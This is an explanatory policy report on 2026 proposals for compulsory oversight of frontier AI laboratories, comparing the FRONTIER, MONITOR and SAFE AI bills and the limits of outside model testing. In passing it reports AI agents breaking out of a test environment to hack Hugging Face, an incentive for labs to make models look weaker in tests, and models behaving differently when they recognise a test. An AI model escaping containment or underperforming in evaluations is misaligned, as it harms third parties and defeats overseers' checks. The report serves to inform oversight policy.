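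In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. One Anthropic researcher resigned over AI's risks. The company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February.

These accounts carry weight because their sources had inside knowledge of the technology. As reported, though, they were mainly judgements about where AI is heading. A claim that a laboratory had hidden a particular test result would be a stronger argument for inspectors, because an inspector could check it.

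### What the employees, lawmakers and campaigners asked for

More than 1,100 AI company employees initially signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on July 28, and the total passed 1,200 a day later. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

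The letter called for building on existing work "to monitor frontier model releases", according to the text in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, but did not ask for compulsory inspections. Still, an agreement to slow down would be of little use if nobody could check whether the companies were keeping it, so the request leads towards monitoring.

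The letter's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter was therefore a request from some of the industry's leaders as well as a protest by its staff.

In a letter of September 4, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers asked the laboratories not to wait for governments to act and called for a jointly negotiated framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but said the framework should not replace legislation.

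The clearest demand for compulsory monitoring came on September 16, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They called for the government to set binding safety standards and for independent evaluators to examine models before companies used them internally or released them. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law.

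Public opinion was moving in the same direction. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. That doesn't show that they want government inspectors, since people who are worried about AI may not trust officials either.

### Amodei's two proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long supported some regulation, and in September he called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face hack, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of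 dollars in damage. This forecast comes from one well-informed person with a large stake in the industry, and the essay doesn't derive the figures from a model.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. The model is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank.
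2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of others.

On November 30 Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what companies would have to accept:

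- a risk assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- testing by government agencies or by organisations that the government licenses
- embedded evaluators
- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, perhaps a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one
- limits on how fast abilities advance across the industry

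Under the proposal, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, describes the combination as close to a licence to train. That description seems right, and the proposal goes well beyond what the federal government can do now. Amodei also suggested tying the limits to what a model can do and how well its developer protects it, instead of capping computation. A company could then move faster by improving its safeguards.

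Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They also wanted shared limits on AI's abilities but, as Parekh points out, gave governments no role in enforcing them. Both companies say they favour restraint, so they disagree mostly about who should have the power to impose it.

### The case for making it compulsory

Supporters' main objection is that the companies control the information. The coalition accepts that companies have become more open, but says that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In the METR investigation, for example, OpenAI chose to admit the investigators and set the period they could study, and nobody else could make it answer the questions the investigators had agreed not to pursue. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it barely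 touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that a voluntary system can punish honesty, because a company that describes an accident in detail faces more scrutiny than a rival that keeps quiet. They want reports to be compulsory before anyone gets hurt, and investigators to have the power to obtain details. They listed basic questions that remained open in July, such as whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI voluntarily answered that question in August.

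A second argument is that companies shouldn't judge their own safety. A laboratory that finds a serious problem has to weigh it against revenue, investors and the fear of falling behind. The coalition argues in its letter that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same reasoning to Amodei, who proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but doesn't want to entrust him with so much power.

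Amodei partly agrees. He writes that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A binding rule would also keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones, the problem the employees described.

### The case against

The most common objection is that officials would abuse the power to approve models. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), published by the free-market James Madison Institute, compares a review before release with China's registry of algorithms. China introduced the registry in 2022 and extended it to generative AI a year later. Officials then began to withhold approval until a model reflected "core socialist values". Loesel fears that an American government might first use reviews to protect against cyberweapons, then use them to question why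 a model disagrees with its policies. He wants CAISI's testing to remain voluntary.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects more to secrecy. He called the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 a mistake because most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was subject to review. He also doubted that intelligence agencies could do much in 30 days to make a model safer. Ball accepts some federal rules, though, and has said that frontier development is a national matter and that Congress should pass a law that overrides state ones.

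Delay is a related worry. The policy analyst Neil Chilson noted that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model needs review or which partners may have it afterwards. Officials could use both gaps to favour some companies. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its largest firms, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). But Sacks defended the executive order's 30-day review, arguing that companies could comply without delaying a release. He argued that overseeing every new model would discourage free speech and innovation, and acknowledged a danger that the review could grow into an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

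Trump went further in a post on September 14, writing that the idea of AI taking over the world "is a HOAX" and that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just said China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. The second point reflects a fear that rules would slow American laboratories while Chinese ones caught up.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society gradually, because people and organisations will be slow to adapt to it. They therefore give priority to reforming institutions and making society more resilient, for instance so that a hospital can withstand a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used. This doesn't rule out inspecting laboratories, but it suggests that governments should spend most of their limited money and attention elsewhere.

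### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument depends on whether AI is about to speed up its own development. The think tank IFP examined the claims in the employees' letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It found much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI's abilities or how dangerous it would be. The evidence is enough to reject the word "hoax", but it doesn't establish Amodei's timetable. IFP still thought some preparation was justified, though sceptics can reply that preparation need not include a power to stop training.

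It is also unclear whether compulsory monitoring would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered it, though he is not a neutral judge. Testing before release would not have helped, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

Better internal monitoring probably would have helped. OpenAI says the system it now uses to check models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had such a system before the incident but was not running it on these tests. Opponents of new rules can point out that OpenAI found and corrected this failure without a regulator. Supporters can answer that an embedded evaluator might have asked beforehand why the tests were not monitored, or passed on the warning signs from May. The evidence supports oversight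 of internal work, but gives little support for a review that begins shortly before release.

Both sides use the government's conduct in 2026 as evidence about political misuse. Critics see the sudden export order against Anthropic as a sign of how officials would use formal approval powers. Amodei instead concludes that any decision to block a model should follow a defined procedure, so that companies don't face "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Officials held back models that summer without a licensing statute, so avoiding such a statute is not enough to prevent the abuse that Loesel fears. A statute with published criteria and court review would give a company better grounds to resist, but a determined administration could still apply it unfairly. Ball's colleague Samuel Hammond, who welcomed the executive order, suggests putting a civilian body such as CAISI, rather than the intelligence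 agencies, at the centre of testing.

Trump's and Sacks's arguments about regulatory capture are hard to reconcile. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", but rules that would ruin the leading laboratories would be unlikely to protect them. Capture is still a real risk, because a large company can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers, and industry-wide limits could make it harder for a rival to overtake the leader. Supporters can reply that parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic, because the government could stop its training runs and complying with the rules would not protect it from lawsuits. The risk also depends on who writes the standards, which is why the coalition wants the government to write them.

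The dispute over China depends partly on how long a review would take compared with the American lead. CAISI's evaluations put two leading Chinese open-weight models six to eight months behind American ones. A 30-day review would equal an eighth to a sixth of that lead, and the laboratory would go on developing its next model while the release was delayed. The waiting period Amodei suggests, perhaps 60 to 90 days, would matter more. At worst it would use up a quarter to half of the lead, although researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

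Amodei would offset this with tighter controls on chips, no remote access to data centres for Chinese companies, better security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Whether these measures would make up for the lost time is uncertain. But China also regulates AI, at least in products offered to the public. Loesel, who opposes American approvals, says the Chinese government can already veto such products.

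Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That was true of the White House, but Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed the September plan. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

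## What would the bills before the US Congress in late 2026 add?

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Each would create a federal regulator and let the government block a dangerous model. No existing statute does either. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require laboratories to get approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast models improve.

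### What the three proposals share

In all three the regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the proposals, which line up like this:

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Form in early December 2026 | revised bill | bill announced on December 3 | discussion draft |
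| Who tests models | private verification organisations | private verification organisations | government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval needed for each release | no | yes | no, but models must meet federal standards |
| Government can block a dangerous model | yes | yes | yes |
| Limits on the pace of progress | no | no | yes |
| Stronger state laws | stay in force | stay in force | stay in force |

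The power to block a model would matter even if the government never used it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models using an export law that contains no standard for a model's safety. Any of these bills would give officials a power that Congress wrote specifically for blocking models. A company that objected would probably also have a better chance in court, because judges can normally review an agency's decisions under a statute, whereas the export law exempts most decisions from the usual rules.

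A regulator in the Commerce Department could come under pressure from the White House. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time, and two former officials have said that the White House was already asking staff at the department's testing centre to report to it informally. A new statute would not by itself protect the regulator from that kind of pressure. The SAFE sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

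### How FRONTIER changed

The sponsors' willingness to leave stronger state laws in force is new. On June 4, 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, with two more members from each party, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan significant criticism. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to back the bill. Industry, civil society and labour groups all publicly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

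On July 23 the same six members introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. One of them, the Democrat Scott Peters, still praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had long sought an override, has not put his name to it, most likely because of that change. Trahan says the two are still talking.

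Laboratories would therefore have to follow a federal law in addition to the state ones. A company in California would still have to report incidents to the state, and from 2028 a large developer covered by the Illinois law would still need an independent audit.

### FRONTIER: private verifiers and the company's own rules

The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. A company would count as a frontier developer as soon as it began training such a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

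That threshold is the same as California's and has the same weakness, because Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing power. But *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) points out that the regulator could change the threshold by rule. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 would have required a joint resolution of Congress to do that.

The July version also sorts developers by size. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, much as California already requires, and report safety incidents. State attorneys general could opt in to receive those reports. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to continually assess how they govern themselves, monitor their models and reduce risks. An under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers, set minimum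 requirements for the frameworks and evaluate the incident reports.

The main gain over California's law is that someone outside the company would check its statements, but the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards. For example, a laboratory's framework might allow it to release a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, as long as its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests. A verifier could test whether the filters stop 95%. But if 95% is too low, the verifier would have no federal standard to cite, and the government would probably have to either accept the figure or block the model.

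In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, which exposed another gap. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, wanted to add rules on containment, the measures that stop a model from reaching systems outside its test environment. He also pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. There is no public sign that the session took place.

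### MONITOR: approval before release

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as the core of a "major AI safety package", in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, verification organisations would examine advanced models, and developers could not release them until the government approved them.

The two bills have opposite effects when the regulator does nothing. Under FRONTIER, a release goes ahead unless officials step in, so a regulator with too few staff would let models through without proper review. Under MONITOR, the same regulator would hold up every model in the queue, including harmless ones. Unreviewed releases put the public at risk, while delays cost companies money and would make them complain loudly, which might persuade Congress to pay for more staff.

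Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That is partly right, since OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 until officials agreed to it, although no law required this. MONITOR would improve on this informal system mainly if it gave companies the published criteria, deadlines and appeals they now lack. Of the bills, it comes closest to the "FDA for AI" that David Sacks has warned about.

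In September Schiff had called putting "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law to require this of every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill instead gives the evaluation to verification organisations. These could in principle station staff at a laboratory, but the staff would be private employees, not officials.

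The approval requirement covers release, so on its own it would not stop a laboratory from using a model internally while it waited for approval, or from using one it never meant to sell.

### SAFE: government evaluators inside the company

Of these bills, the SAFE AI Act would involve the government most closely in the laboratories' work. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to write safety frameworks and report incidents. The outline's sponsors promise an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and civil penalties for violations, though their announcement does not specify the amounts.

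The main practical reason for placing evaluators in the company is that the tests come before internal use, so the evaluators would have to know about a model by the time its training ended. Today CAISI and UK AISI usually see a model when its developer decides to send it, often shortly before the launch. A resident evaluator could follow a training run, ask why its results had jumped, and start preparing tests for an unexpected ability. Anthropic has already promised to admit evaluators from outside organisations, but it can choose them and could withdraw the promise. Under SAFE the evaluators would be public employees, and the company would have to let them in.

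The draft would also make developers broadly liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation from the developer, which could not defend itself by saying that it never meant its agents to break in. This might make laboratories as careful about testing as a fine would, since a single incident could have many victims and each could sue.

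### Lessons from nuclear plants and banks

Two US industries already have resident inspectors, and nuclear power is one of them. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require a plant's owner to provide office space for the inspectors and give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The inspectors report what they find, and the commission decides whether to issue an order. SAFE divides the work similarly between evaluators and the Commerce Secretary.

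An account on the company's internal systems would be an AI evaluator's equivalent of walking freely around a plant, since there is little to see in an office full of programmers. An evaluator who could read training logs, research messages and the results of unfinished tests would learn far more than one who had only a desk and a weekly briefing.

The nuclear comparison is less helpful on how inspectors would judge what they see. A resident inspector can check a pump against a detailed licence and decades of engineering rules, and the reactor will change little in a year. An evaluator at an AI laboratory would face a new model every few months. The government would first have to write standards for judging the models, and then keep revising them.

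Large banks are more like AI laboratories, because they also change their products quickly and keep their most important secrets on computers. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, work full time at the biggest ones, but their record is mixed. In 2012, dozens of federal examiners were working at JPMorgan while traders in its London office lost about $6 billion on derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on these trades out of its reports to the regulator.

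An incident like the Hugging Face hack could happen again without a laboratory breaking any rule on the release of models, because the models behind the hack came from research that OpenAI never planned to turn into a product. An evaluator who worked only with the product teams might have seen nothing unusual, so resident evaluators are useful only if they can choose which parts of the laboratory to examine.

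Residents may also grow too friendly with the people they watch. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one site. The problem could be worse at AI laboratories, which can offer an evaluator a job at several times a government salary.

### Limiting how fast models improve

SAFE is the first of these bills to directly address the worry that AI will speed up its own development. It would let CAISI require a company to set and stay within limits on how quickly its models' abilities improve, or on the inputs it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require the company to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The oversight clause seems the more direct way to do this, because officials could insist that a person approve each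 major experiment or each change to the next model.

The draft does not specify a speed. CAISI already rates models on a scale where a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose, as an example, that CAISI limited a laboratory to a gain of 100 points every three months. The odds could then rise by a factor of 10^(100/400), or about 1.8, each quarter. If the old model solved a task half the time, a new one at the limit would solve it 64% of the time after three months and 91% after a year.

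A company learns exactly what a model can do only after training it, so it could exceed a bound of this kind without meaning to. CAISI would then have to decide what the company may do with a model that already exists. In practice, the bound would probably limit the use and release of models more than their creation. An overall score can also hide a large increase in one ability, like the one UK AISI found in hacking between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so CAISI would need separate bounds for the most dangerous abilities.

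Officials can check limits on inputs in advance. For example, they could cap the computation for a training run or the number of AI agents that work on the next model. But researchers keep getting more out of the same computation, so officials would have to keep lowering the computation cap for it to have the same effect.

Either kind of bound gives a company a reason to make its models look weaker in tests than they are. Evaluators who can see the company's internal results would have a good chance of noticing this, which is an argument for keeping the two parts of SAFE together.

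### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would start only 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this timing the draft's biggest problem.

Some delay would be normal, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards. Similarly, the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for two years. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months of 2026, and at that rate it would release about seven more models before the evaluators arrived.

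The emergency power would not fill the gap well because, without evaluators in the laboratories, the Secretary would have to decide with about as little information as officials had when they acted against Anthropic in June. Congress could reduce the problem by having the simplest duties take effect at once. Companies could begin reporting incidents and give a few officials access to their test results without waiting 18 months, even if the standards take longer.

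### One model under each bill

Suppose Congress passes one of the three bills, unamended, on July 1, 2027. A large laboratory finishes training a model on February 1, 2029, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It wants its engineers to start using the model that day and plans to sell it from April 2. The model turns out to be better at hacking than any before it.

Under FRONTIER, the engineers could start on February 1 without government approval if the company's own framework allowed it. The verification organisation, already assessing the company, could check whether the company had followed the framework and how well its safeguards worked. The model would go on sale on April 2, also without government approval, unless the Commerce Department had decided by then that it was too dangerous.

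MONITOR's approval rule would not stop the engineers from starting on February 1 either. A verification organisation would examine the model, and the government would consider its findings when deciding whether to allow the release. If officials were still undecided on April 2, the launch would have to wait, even if every test had gone well.

SAFE's main measures would have applied since January 1, 2029. The engineers could not start using the model internally on February 1, because the evaluators would have to test it first. If testing took three weeks, they could start on February 22. The evaluators would compare the model's hacking ability and safeguards with the federal standards. If the model fell short, the company would have to improve the safeguards and have it retested, and the Secretary could block it if it still seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI might also find that the jump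 in ability exceeded a limit it had set. If everything went well, the company could still launch on April 2.

Suppose that in March, while the engineers are using the model, its agents break into a supplier's computers. Under SAFE, the evaluators would already be on site, and the supplier could seek compensation. Under MONITOR or FRONTIER, the government would rely more on reports from the company and its verifier.

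If the laboratory had finished the same model in February 2028, SAFE would have done much less. The evaluators would not yet have started work, and officials could have used only the emergency power.

### Prospects in the next Congress

FRONTIER and MONITOR, like the bills of 2025, will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027. The SAFE sponsors had not introduced a bill by early December. Beyer said in November that they were still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments on the text.

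The sponsors' position will improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the July bill. In September, she and Beyer led members of both parties in urging the House's Republican leaders to act on AI, but the leaders did not (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Trahan has since argued that Democrats can't wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver the safeguards that voters want.

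The obstacle is still Republican votes, which Democrats would need to pass most bills in the Senate and to override a veto. Maloy is so far the only Republican to sponsor any of the three bills. Another House Republican, Nathaniel Moran, has urged his party to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, a position compatible with a weaker bill than SAFE.

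President Trump has dismissed the fear of AI taking over the world as a hoax, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The administration also reviews some models before release. It might sign a law requiring such audits and reviews, particularly if the law left decisions with the Commerce Secretary. It would be less willing to accept limits on the pace of AI progress.

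The most obvious thing Republicans could ask for in return is an override of state laws. A September draft by Senate negotiators would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats have less reason to accept such a bargain now than when they were in the minority. But without it they may get no federal law, and California, New York and Illinois can't order a laboratory to hold back a model.

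Congress could instead pass a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. CAISI would learn more about the problem that SAFE's bounds address, but the bill would not give it any bounds to impose. The bill should be easier to pass than SAFE, and it could produce measurements that a later Congress would need to set a limit. Even if Congress agreed on SAFE quickly and the president signed it in June 2027, most of its measures would not begin until December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

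## How much can outsiders learn about a proprietary model?

The bills before Congress all assume that an outsider, whether an official or a private verifier, can find out how dangerous a model is. How much outsiders can learn depends mostly on their access. Someone with an ordinary customer account can show that a model does something dangerous, but not that it never will. Someone with the weights and the company's records can answer many more questions. In the United States and Britain, companies still decide who gets that access. After METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, the public got its conclusions but not most of the supporting evidence.

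### From a customer's account to the company's files

Suppose an official wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

**Public interface.** With a customer's account, the official can ask for help in many different ways and see what the product does for its users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and the tests are easy to repeat. It also avoids some of the risks of deeper access, such as leaks. But if the official gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or never received the question because a filter blocked it.

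CAISI and UK AISI can often test a model through an interface with reduced safeguards, which shows whether the model can give a usable method at all. A poor answer doesn't prove that it can't, since the tester may have asked badly or given the model too little time or the wrong tools.

**Visible reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies often hide the raw version from customers. A tester who can read it might find that the model knew the right step but left it out, or that it reached a correct answer by luck. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that, for a full risk assessment, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice probably need to give outside evaluators the chain of thought and several versions of the model. Evaluators with only basic access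 are likely to find just the obvious weaknesses. Even the raw reasoning doesn't fully record how a model reached its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is harmless.

**Ability to retrain the model.** Some abilities don't show up in ordinary questioning. A short round of fine-tuning on biology, for example, might turn vague answers into precise ones, which would show the official what thieves could do with stolen weights. The company can allow this without handing over the weights by running the training on its own servers. If the fine-tuning fails, someone with more money and better data might still succeed.

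**Weights.** A tester with the weights can examine the calculations inside the model, including gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A program can use gradients to search for wording that defeats the safeguards, where a person would have to guess. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such attacks are more efficient than black-box ones, and that withstanding them gives stronger assurance that a model's safeguards work. Tools for interpreting a model's internal workings can also give better evidence of what it has learned, though nobody can yet get a complete list of its abilities from the weights. An official also can't learn from the weights how the company uses the model, or whether it has a stronger one.

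**Internal documents and staff.** Casper and colleagues call access to these "outside-the-box" access. The official could learn whether the company's own testers found that the model helped novices, what managers did about it, and whether engineers had removed papers on viruses from the training data. The official could also learn which tests the company skipped, and therefore which ones to run. Anything that nobody wrote down, or that the company keeps out of the files it shares, remains hidden.

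When Casper and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading private models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation. They argued that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Google had claimed while lobbying the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

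Companies have since given testers further access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. The EU's AI Office can now legally demand a model's weights. The 2024 paper's main point, that testers need more than a model's answers, has therefore gained considerable acceptance, although access still varies by company and by test.

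### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers ask a model 10,000 dangerous questions and it never gives a dangerous answer. If the true chance of failure on each question is p, the chance of getting n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, the testers look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

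(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is always about three divided by the number of tests, provided that number is large. For a model that receives a billion similar questions a day, the limit works out as:

1,000,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 300,000 failures a day

The figure of 300,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. The true number could be zero, but the testers can't rule out 300,000 from those results. To lower the limit to one failure a day, they would need about three billion tests without a failure.

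The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If the testers wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they may have learned little more than 100 tests would have told them.
- The test questions resemble real use. Testers often choose unusually hard questions, in which case the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower. If they overlook a language or a topic, it may be higher.
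- Whoever grades the answers notices every failure. This is difficult when the question is whether a long laboratory protocol would work.
- The model and its safeguards stay the same after the test.

Malicious users violate the second assumption because they don't ask questions at random. They look for wording that works, then reuse and share it. A weakness might appear only once in a million random tests, but people who know about it could exploit it nearly every time.

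Failures are even harder to rule out on long tasks, because testers can complete fewer runs. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on its hardest network, typically for about 15 hours each time. That was enough to show that the model could break in. But even if a model attacked no unauthorized targets in 12 runs, it could still do so in up to about 22% of runs.

The best practical reason for giving testers deeper access is that it lets them search where failures are likely instead of asking billions of random questions. They can do this if they have the model's gradients or know where the company's own staff ran into trouble. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the model is safe, and unlike random testing it doesn't yield a simple percentage, but it can be much better evidence than a larger number of ordinary tests.

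### Short tests, changing models and early use

*Expanding External Access* treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks under the Code of Practice. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November 2026, about a week before launch, using a network that had taken five months to prepare. Four days can be enough to find an ability when the test is ready and the model passes it. They are much less useful for showing that an ability is absent, because testers may have to try many approaches and build new tests.

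A test result also applies only to the version tested. The company may train the model further before release or change a filter afterwards. When Fable 5 came back with a new filter in July 2026, earlier measurements of its safeguards no longer applied. Even if the model stays the same, customers can connect it to new tools. Testers can repeat their most important tests on the final version and after major updates, provided the company tells them about the changes and maintains their access. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

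The timing problem is greatest when a company uses a model internally before any outsider has tested it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased model known only as Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The report covered events only through July 15, so it was already several weeks out of date when it was published. Mowshowitz comments that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but was now quite a while.

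### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports before it got its closest look at the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

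In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a finished report can find gaps in its argument, but they will struggle to notice facts the company left out.

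For the assessment it published on November 5, METR got to see much more. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. Anthropic also gave them internal data on:

- pretraining and reinforcement learning
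- the computation used for training in each domain
- benchmark scores of unreleased models
- headcount and the staff's use of AI
- the company's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts for a future model

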